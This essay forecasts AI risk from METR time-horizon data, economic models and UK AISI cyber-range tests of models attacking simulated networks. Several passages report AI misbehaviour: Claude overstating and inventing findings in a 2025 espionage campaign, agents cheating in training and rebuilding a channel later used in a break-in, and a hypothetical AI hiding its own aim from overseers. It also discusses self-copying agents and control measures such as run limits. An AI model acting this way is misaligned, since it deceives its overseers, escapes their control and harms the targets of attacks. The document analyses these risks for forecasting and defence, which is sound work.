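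The timing of recent progress is some evidence that depth and persistence advance together. Epoch AI tested four measures for recent acceleration and found it in three: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One change in training thus improved performance on both hard mathematics and long software tasks. However, programs can check answers in both fields, so the same method could have worked on each separately.

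In the deep world, depth can't get far ahead of persistence for long. In the contingent world, the order depends on where developers spend their money, and they are spending heavily on agents that can work alone. A developer could also build a system for one purpose. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low index score while being very capable in its own field, so a modest score wouldn't rule out a dangerous hacking system.

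### Similar growth from different starting points

In 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Science questions, contest mathematics and programming all had time horizons between about 50 minutes and a little over 200, doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind the others. Poor tools may explain some of that gap, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its designers. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

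These comparisons make sense only if the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI, and in some fields it doesn't. In METR's tests of video understanding, a video's length barely affected whether a model answered correctly. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict success either.

For METR's own software tasks, the relationship holds up well. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian re-examined the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a statistical model that jointly estimates how hard each task is for AI and how that difficulty varies with human time. Difficulty rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was flat. The model also gives each system a single ability score, which they plotted without converting it into a time horizon. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published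 time horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). On this suite, a time horizon therefore closely approximates a measure of one general software ability.

The tasks stop at about 30 hours, which limits how far the agreement supports a forecast about weeks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the line to stay straight beyond that. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a month, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, AI systems will cross that range unexpectedly fast, but they will stall if it steepens. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work.

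### Turning a gap in level into a lag in time

Depth and persistence can grow at the same rate even if one is ahead of the other. If two savings accounts earn the same interest rate and one holds ten times as much as the other, it will always hold ten times as much, and the smaller account will reach any given sum a fixed time after the larger.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the lag. If a time horizon now stands at $h$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $L$ months it is $h\cdot 2^{L/d}$. Setting this equal to the required time horizon $R$ and solving gives

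$$L = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{R}{h}\right)$$

Suppose a system has a time horizon of 3 hours and a project needs 160 hours, or four working weeks. The project is about 53 times as long as the horizon, so the horizon must double about 5.7 times to reach it. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a little faster than the average since 2023, the lag is about 21 months. If it doubles every 7 months, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the lag is about 40 months.

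The starting figure depends on the success rate required. The illustrative system from the previous section had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. Reaching 160 hours from the 50% horizon takes only 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. The four-week test requires five successes in ten projects, so 50% is the more suitable standard. But the formula counts human working hours, and a project that lasts 28 calendar days might contain only a few dozen of them.

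The order of arrival depends on the difference between two lags. Suppose a decisive exploit would take a specialist 120 hours and the long project 160, and the system is equally good at both kinds of work. The system could then complete the project only 0.4 doublings after the exploit, which is six weeks at the faster rate and three months at the slower. This is the strongest case for the view that the two abilities advance together, because a step that would itself take a specialist weeks is almost as long as the project.

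Two adjustments widen the gap:

- Retries favour the exploit. Needing only a 2% success rate instead of 50% is worth 2.5 doublings under Ord's half-life model, which adds 9 months at the faster rate and 17 at the slower.
- Jaggedness probably favours it too. If the system's time horizon in the kind of work a long project requires is a tenth of its time horizon in hacking, that adds 3.3 doublings, or 12 months and 23 months. METR warned in its January note that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold difference would add 24 months at the faster rate and 47 at the slower.

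With retries alone, the total lead is about 10 months at the faster rate and 20 at the slower. If "well before" means at least twelve months, the two abilities count as arriving together in the first case, while the exploit comes well before the project in the second. The system is equally uneven in both cases, but faster progress closes a given gap in ability in less time. A twelve-month lead requires a combined advantage of about tenfold at a doubling time of 3.6 months, but only a little over threefold at 7 months.

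Errors in METR's numbers have a limited effect on these results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and a 10% change would move a 21-month lag by about two months. The time horizons were much less certain. A plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate. Such an error would mostly cancel out of the difference between two lags if it affected both kinds of work equally. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

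### A better start or a better use of time

The lag formula assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, has distinguished two kinds of improvement that bear on whether this will hold. An AI system can improve its baseline, so that it does better however much time it has, or its slope, which is how well it turns extra time into better results. People start slowly and keep making progress for months, while AI systems tend to start far ahead and then level off.

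METR's curves allow a rough version of this, with the length of the task standing in for the time available. The log-odds of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b\,\log_2 t$$

where $a$ is the baseline and $b$ is how much each doubling of task length costs. The 50% time horizon is $2^{a/b}$. For GPT-5, $a$ is 4.1 and $b$ is 0.58, which gives a little over two hours. The table starts from GPT-5's curve and applies three equal improvements of each kind, sized so that the first step is about the same. Each baseline improvement adds 0.86 to $a$, and each slope improvement takes 0.1 off $b$.

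| Improvements made | 50% time horizon, baseline gains only | 50% time horizon, slope gains only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| One | 6.3 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Two | 17 hours | 30 hours |
| Three | 49 hours | 426 hours |

Baseline gains multiply the time horizon by the same factor each time, so growth stays exponential and the lag formula holds. Slope gains multiply it by a factor that grows with each improvement, so long tasks become feasible suddenly, and a lag that looked like 21 months could be much shorter. If AI progress shifts from baseline gains to slope gains, the view that the two abilities arrive together becomes much more plausible.

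According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, GPT-5 did better than METR's human testers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and worse on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slightly worse baseline than earlier models, but its success rate fell with task length almost as slowly as the testers' did (a slope of 0.40). Its curve meets theirs at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against reading much into that number because METR's testers had weak incentives. If people who tried harder succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of about a fifth, the crossing point would drop to 36 minutes.

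So far the data don't establish a steady improvement in slope. Even among OpenAI's models, the slope has moved noisily, and a naive extrapolation doesn't reach the human testers' slope until about 2029. Nguyen and Fithian found that a curve with one slope for all 26 systems predicted unseen results better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. Either progress has come mostly from better baselines, or the data are too sparse to show differences in slope. The first explanation would count slightly against the idea that depth and persistence advance together, because AI systems would have been completing longer tasks mainly by starting each task from a stronger position, without getting much better at using the later hours.

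### Work that no program can score

A critic can accept all of these correlations and still question whether they extend to other kinds of task. A general factor summarises only the benchmarks used to derive it, and nearly all of those have answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning improves performance fastest on such tasks. If negotiating with a contractor or choosing which of two failing plans to abandon depends on a different factor, mathematics and coding scores would not measure it. METR made much the same point about its comparison of nine benchmarks, and added that researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon.

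METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and although models did poorly on them, their judgement could still be improving at the same rate as their coding. Whether it is improving that fast is the more important question, and answering it takes repeated measurements over a year or more.

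Self-driving is the only field in METR's comparison with real-world data instead of benchmark results, and it is also the slowest to improve. The time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, the 5.7 doublings from 3 hours to 160 would take nine and a half years. Driving has peculiar demands, and a single case can't show how fast project management will improve. But it does show that abilities aren't guaranteed to improve at the same rate outside benchmarks, and if the rates differ, the lag between two abilities grows every year.

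That would strengthen the case that AI could become able to take a decisive step in hacking early. In biology, if AI systems are last to acquire judgement that takes a long time to verify, the ability to fix the protocol and the ability to carry out a month-long project could both arrive late and close together.

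## The view that the order matters little

Whether depth arrives well before persistence may matter less than the two previous views imply. A criminal group that can follow a plan itself doesn't need a persistent AI. Large numbers of ordinary AI agents might do serious damage without solving a hard problem. Institutions and physical work might also move so slowly that neither ability changes much when it first appears.

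### A project with one weak link

An economic model explains why a person and an AI can be much more capable together than apart. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind destroyed it. In the model, every task has to go right. If $q_i$ is the chance that whoever does task $i$ does it properly, and mistakes are independent, a project with $n$ tasks succeeds with probability

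$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n.$$

One very low number ruins the product, however high the others are. Coey extends the model to people working with AI. If splitting up the work costs little, each task goes to whoever does it better, and the formula uses the higher of the two success rates for each task. Some invented figures show how large the effect can be:

| | Hard technical step | Keeping to the plan for weeks | Dealing with people and equipment | Whole project |
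|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group alone | 1% | 80% | 80% | 0.6% |
| AI alone | 60% | 5% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Group using AI | 60% | 80% | 80% | 38% |

Now suppose the AI's success rate at keeping to the plan rises from 5% to 50%. The AI's own chance of completing the project rises tenfold, to 6%, but the group's chance stays at 38% because its members are still better than the AI at keeping to the plan. For this group, only the AI's ability to do the hard step matters. A talented but disorganised hacker, by contrast, would gain most from an AI that can keep to a plan.

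Kremer assumed that quantity can't replace quality within a project, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. That assumption fails when a task can be checked and retried, so the AI can do well in the first column even if most of its attempts fail.

AI may also improve the work that people keep. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, where output is the product of the tasks' qualities. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends longer on the rest. If a machine takes over eight of ten equal tasks, the worker has five times as long for each of the other two.

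### How people and AI divided the work in a 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as whether to move from studying a target to attacking it and which data to take.

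In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that pace, one person could keep between 6 and 120 such runs going at once.

Most of the persistence came from outside the model. Software around Claude kept track of the operation, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from sessions over several days. Claude also wrote detailed notes so that an operator could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. After the first intrusions met their goals, the group apparently passed its access to other teams for sustained operations, so people seem to have done the longest-running part of the work themselves.

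The placement of the approvals also fits the O-ring model. Kremer shows that when tasks are done in sequence, the most reliable workers should do the later ones, because a mistake there wastes more of the work already done. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he added the face and hands.

The 80 to 90% figure is probably less reliable than it looks. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude and couldn't see what the group did elsewhere, so it may have missed a good deal of human planning. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which would reduce the number of runs one person could supervise. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks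 on this scale, but the campaign doesn't show that, because the group behind it was well resourced.

### Why a pair rarely gets the best of both

The 38% in the table assumes that every task goes to whoever is better at it, which is hard to arrange in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people and an AI on 952 questions. People's majority answer was right on 49.9% of the questions, and the AI was right on 68.9%. Perfect sorting of questions between them would have given 77.8%, but the hybrid system reached only 69.3%, about a twentieth of the possible gain over the AI alone.

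The AI's confidence explains part of the problem. It was less confident on the questions that only people got right than on those it answered correctly, but it was least confident on the questions that both it and people got wrong. If the AI hands people the questions it is least sure about, they will mostly receive ones they can't answer either.

This matters less to a group that already knows which piece it is missing, because it can find out that an exploit doesn't work without sorting through a thousand questions. It matters more for the rest of a project. Coey notes that messy jobs may not divide neatly into separate tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) show that a firm may do best by giving AI some steps that people do better, if this lets the AI work through an unbroken run of steps. They also find that AI is more likely to perform a step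 in practice when it performs the neighbouring ones.

An AI's persistence can therefore help a criminal group even when the group is better than the AI at keeping to the plan. If the AI can work longer without interruption, the group has fewer reviews to do, so the same number of people can attack more targets. The order in which the two abilities arrive affects how much the group can do, but not whether it can act.

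### An AI with an aim of its own

The argument that people can supply the persistence holds for misuse because a person already has the aim. It fails for an AI pursuing its own aim against the wishes of the people running it. Nobody would keep track of the plan for that AI or remind it what it was doing, so the row for AI alone applies, where raising persistence from 5% to 50% makes a tenfold difference.

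A scaffold would still help by saving the AI's notes and restarting it to keep it running. But the AI would have to take up the same aim each time it read those notes, and hide that aim from anyone who might object. It could also hire people, or deceive them, to do tasks it was bad at, although managing them for weeks is itself long-horizon work. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR's researchers did not think the models they studied in 2026 could hide such behaviour on a large scale.

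### Harm through numbers and patience

Persistent agents might also do serious harm before any AI can supply a decisive step. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) gives an early version of this argument. It describes a hypothetical jilted man who uses a malicious program to harass his former partner. The program places harassing calls, applies for credit cards in her name and finds her again after she moves. By the time he regrets it, copies are running on thousands of computers and he can't stop them. The program has to be persistent to do all this, but it doesn't need great intelligence.

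METR (2024) considered AI agents that copy themselves outside human control. It found no decisive barriers to their multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Agents in such numbers can be dangerous because many institutions rely on large-scale action being hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that AI could make such action easy enough to overwhelm systems built for the amount of input that humans produce. A small court that can handle a few hundred filings a month might stop working if it received 50,000, even if every one were mediocre.

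Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give the economics of attacking many easy targets instead of one hard one. In their simple model, an attack is worth

$$(\text{profit per victim}) \times (\text{number of victims}) - (\text{cost of finding and building it}).$$

Criminals have concentrated on products with millions of users because an attack costs too much to recoup from a few thousand. If AI makes attacks cheap, less popular products become worth attacking too. A thousand attacks that each cost 10,000 people $100 do a billion dollars of damage, as much as one attack that costs 10 million people $100 each. If a tenth of the small attacks fail, the total damage falls by only a tenth.

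Carlini and colleagues' argument doesn't require much persistence from AI, though, because each small attack can be a short task and a person with a simple program can launch a thousand of them. It shows that many short attacks can cause harm, but it gives little evidence about whether agents that work for weeks will come first. A thousand separate attacks might also fall outside California's definition of a catastrophe, which counts damage from a single incident. And the comparison assumed that AI couldn't break into the best-protected systems, which was a fair description of models in May 2025. By 2026, CSIS was describing AI that could find and exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale than teams of human experts.

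Patience matters more for political influence. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* about groups of cooperating agents that imitate human social life. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm more strictly, as agents that keep at least partly stable identities, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue a common aim with some independence. It finds that the components are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. CSIS adds that generating propaganda is the easy part, because influence also requires an audience and a presence on the platforms people use.

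Some routes to catastrophe involve no decisive step. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth and power making one another worse until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. This is hard to test because it doesn't identify one event to forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an AI with specialised skills, wide access or many copies can matter without outperforming people at everything. But it points out that this doesn't show moderately capable systems could permanently end humanity or its freedom. Showing that would require a credible path to that outcome, including why safeguards fail and why the survivors can't recover. There is a much stronger case that persistent agents could cause a billion dollars of damage than that they could cause anything irreversible.

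### Limits outside the AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in the technology will. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), while expecting AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless people reform them.

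Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, have a model that expresses the same intuition. All tasks are essential, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. One version of their formula for total output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{Y_1}+\frac{1}{Y_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{Y_n}},$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. If a project has ten tasks at a level of 1, total output is 0.1. Even if AI supplies an unlimited amount of nine of them, output only rises to 1. If the tenth task is growing something in a laboratory, no amount of depth or persistence at a computer will get past that limit.

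But a decisive step is, by definition, the main obstacle an actor has left. If an actor already has nine tasks at a level of 1 and the tenth at 0.01, raising the tenth to 1 multiplies output about elevenfold. So the limits that Kapoor and colleagues describe reduce the number of actors who are one step away from causing a catastrophe, but they don't protect anyone from the actors who are. The limits are also weaker in hacking, where most of the work takes place on computers.

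Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised a related objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan. She agreed that replacing every job would take a long time, because the most cautious adopters set the pace, but she worried about where the first explosive consequences would appear. Regulation and customers' caution slow helpful uses of AI, but not illegal ones. Narayanan agreed that the world was badly prepared for pandemics even without AI, but he was unsure how much AI added to the danger.

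Kapoor and colleagues' own evidence also suggests that one ability will come before the other. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If the gap keeps growing, AI should become able to write a decisive exploit long before it can run a messy project for weeks. Their view gives reasons to expect less harm from either ability, but not to expect both at the same time.

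### What the order changes in practice

Even if both abilities eventually arrive, the order determines which protections work in the meantime. A one-hour limit on every AI run wouldn't stop a quick exploit, but it would help contain an agent pursuing its own aim, if the agent couldn't start a new run for itself. The limit would be a weak defence against a criminal group using AI for longer jobs, because the group could begin each session with the notes from the last.

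If the decisive step comes first, protection has to focus on who can request that step and what obstacles remain after it. CSIS recommends safeguards for whichever barrier AI is weakening, such as restricting access to the strongest hacking models and screening customers and genetic sequences at companies that make DNA. Checking individual answers is useful but incomplete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that individually acceptable help, such as explaining how a system is built or interpreting its logs, can still remove the obstacle holding an attacker back.

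Persistent activity is easier to notice than a single request. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the 2025 campaign because the activity was sustained, and it then spent ten days tracing the full extent of the operation. If the group had asked for one exploit and never returned, Anthropic would have had only one exchange to examine.

Weak persistent agents may also fail in small ways before stronger ones fail in large ways. Narayanan argues that if weak models spread early, society can build defences against them and strengthen those defences as models improve. Cotra would like harms to appear in small forms first, but she isn't confident they will, because developers might train AI mainly on simulations and their own internal work, then release something far more capable than anything the public has dealt with. The Rogue Replication Timeline, an alternative version of *AI 2027*,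 describes a scenario in which early warnings do help. Self-copying AIs spread from mid-2026, and the constant crises they cause push governments to cooperate.

Real warnings have been harder to interpret. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, found that the more serious ones, including deleted databases, might be due to incompetence instead of hidden aims. It also warns that the same behaviour will do more damage as people entrust agents with more. Warnings also help only if people act on them. CSIS reports that, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI discovered agents in training using shared infrastructure to cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt the channel they later used during the break-in.

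## Is a serious cyberattack one hard step or a long chain?

An exploit has been the standard example of a decisive step so far, but it is only one part of a cyberattack. Someone has to find a flaw in a program and write code that uses it to gain access. The attacker then usually controls only one machine and still has to move through the network to reach the data or equipment they want. If the exploit is the hard part, an AI that solves single bounded problems could put serious attacks within reach of many more people. If moving through the network is the hard part, the AI also has to follow a plan through many steps, or the attacker needs staff who can.

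Published tests cover these parts unevenly. Several benchmarks measure exploit-writing. Tests in simulated networks, called cyber ranges, measure how well an AI moves through a network, mostly starting from inside it. There is much less public evidence on what a really damaging attack needs after that, such as staying hidden from people looking for the intruder.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

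Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it off general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

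The difference matters because an attacker doesn't always need to find a new flaw. Software makers publish flaws when they release the patches that fix them, and many organisations take weeks or months to install the patches. An attacker targeting those organisations already knows the flaw and needs an exploit for it. Against an organisation that patches within days, the attacker needs a flaw that nobody else knows about, and the case that Mythos Preview made those easier to find was weaker.

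The strongest exploit results since then come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports scored 100% on ExploitBench. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, also gives two lower scores. The model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, because the original no longer distinguished between models. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

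The fall from 100% to 39% could mean that the model's training data included descriptions of the older flaws, or that the recent flaws are harder. Either way, 39% is probably the better guide to how the model would do with a newly discovered flaw. That rate is still high for an attacker who can retry. Five independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success, though real attempts are less independent.

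### A chain of 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began building simulated networks called ranges because single exercises test skills in isolation. Its range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to reach a protected database. AISI describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI planted a route for the attacker to find, and the network has no defenders or defensive software. Models aren't penalized for actions that would set off a real company's alarms.

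A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. That is far more than a model can process at once, so the scaffold compresses the record of earlier work during the run, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, initially reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later counted 3 of 10.

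The compounding arithmetic shows how small an improvement can double the success rate on a chain like this. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a 30% success rate would imply a reliability per step of

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963,$$

and a 60% success rate would imply 0.984. About two percentage points per step would separate the two versions of Mythos Preview.

But the other figures don't quite fit a constant 96.3% reliability per step, which would give an average of 18 steps per run, not 22. Since three runs finished and the overall average was 22, the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps, when constant reliability would predict 12. Mythos Preview probably moved quickly through most of the chain and got stuck at a few hard places. AISI also found that models kept making progress as it raised the token budget, up to the 100 million limit. So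 unfinished runs often ran out of budget before finding the way forward, rather than making a fatal mistake. On an undefended network, the view that one mistake ruins a long project looks too pessimistic.

How far the chain lagged behind the single step depends on which single step one counts. AISI also runs capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. If the first expert-level success counts as the single step, the first completed chain followed up to twelve months later, which is a borderline case of "well before". But one success doesn't show that a model can complete such exercises reliably. The first model to finish the chain succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, so a forecaster who wanted reliable single steps would have seen very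 little gap.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give some evidence that skill at short hacking tasks is partly separate from skill at long attack chains. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 short tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, a multi-step range. Open-weight models as a group trailed by four to five months on the short tasks and by more on the ranges. If one general ability explained both results, models that tied on the short tasks should have roughly tied on the chain.

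### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones had an obvious weakness as evidence about serious attacks, because AISI had deliberately planted a route through it. AISI's next test, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, calls it the institute's hardest range to date.

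AISI gave each model a high-level goal, administrative control of the research part of the network, and nothing else. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
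| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 an hour to run, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it was faster.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months, but the five months don't measure how long a human attacker would need. AISI thinks Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference, so Zero Energy is difficult to place on the scale of human working time used for The Last Ones and METR's tasks.

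Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this one network. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all twelve less than one time in twenty. The result is much weaker evidence about another network, where the model could fail all twelve runs if it can't beat the defences.

In tests The Decoder covered, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped. The next model succeeded in every run it completed.

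A separate comparison by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, may help explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% on simulated network attacks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap was wider in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, at 85% and 100%. If those scores carry over to Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol could already follow a chain of steps but couldn't solve the hardest problems in it.

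AISI's description of the successful runs fits this explanation. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen in its earlier ranges. Most of the difficulty seems to have been in original research on a few well-defended services. So although Zero Energy is a chain of steps, it may be better evidence of growing depth than of growing persistence.

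### What the simulated networks left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore measure what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users.

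The network was also easier to attack in several ways than a well-run company's. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits given in AISI's technical report. Some of Windows' built-in protection was off because it clashed with the simulation. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the network's latest security updates were from before September. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

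A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold already in place. This limits what Zero Energy can show about the first stage of an attack. The models found weaknesses for themselves, but nobody knows how they would have done from outside.

The most important thing missing from Zero Energy was a security team. It had automated protection, but nobody reacted when a model tried something suspicious. On a live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and the attacker may lose access. The retry arithmetic depends on failures going unnoticed, and AISI designed the test so that they would. Evasion was the only skill in Irregular's tests on which the two OpenAI models barely differed, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. As a rough illustration, an attack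 that had to get past five independent obstacles, with a 52% chance at each, would succeed about 4% of the time.

That figure understates the attacker's chances in one respect, because an alarm protects a company only if somebody acts on it in time. An attack as quick as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could start after staff leave for the day and finish well before they return the next morning.

The NCSC's response concentrated on this kind of weakness. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said that "the world of cyber has fundamentally changed compared to a year ago" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). In an NCSC post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh describes AI progress as changing the risk calculation for every organisation. According to a Russian-language report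 (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*), the NCSC asked organisations to fix flaws faster, take unnecessary services off the internet, retire outdated systems and respond promptly when they detect an attack. None of this advice is specific to AI. Following it would remove many of the easy targets, against which the evidence for AI's ability is strongest.

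### Two routes to the same danger level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a definition that treats the single step and the chain as alternatives. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI writes, in either of two ways:

- it can, without human help, find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems;
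- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets.

If the decisive step comes first, a model should meet the exploit condition well before the end-to-end condition. The 2026 evidence, if anything, points the other way. AISI says its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are at the Critical level, and singles out their ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The public evidence that models can exploit unknown flaws in real, heavily defended systems is weaker. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on recent flaws, and Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

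This comparison depends on what "hardened" means. Zero Energy follows many good defensive practices, but some of its protections are off and nobody is monitoring it, so it is an easier target than the critical systems in the exploit condition. The exploit condition also requires success in "many" real systems, while a single convincing demonstration could satisfy the other condition. A criminal group that needs only one exploit for one program may get far more help from a model than OpenAI's threshold suggests.

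### How fast hacking time horizons are growing

AISI also measures time horizons on hacking tasks, much as METR does for software. The tasks are short, self-contained exercises. Experts estimate how long each would take a professional, and AISI has timed people on more than a third of them. In the earliest figures, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of task that models completed half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. The report estimated a doubling time of about eight months and described that as an upper bound.

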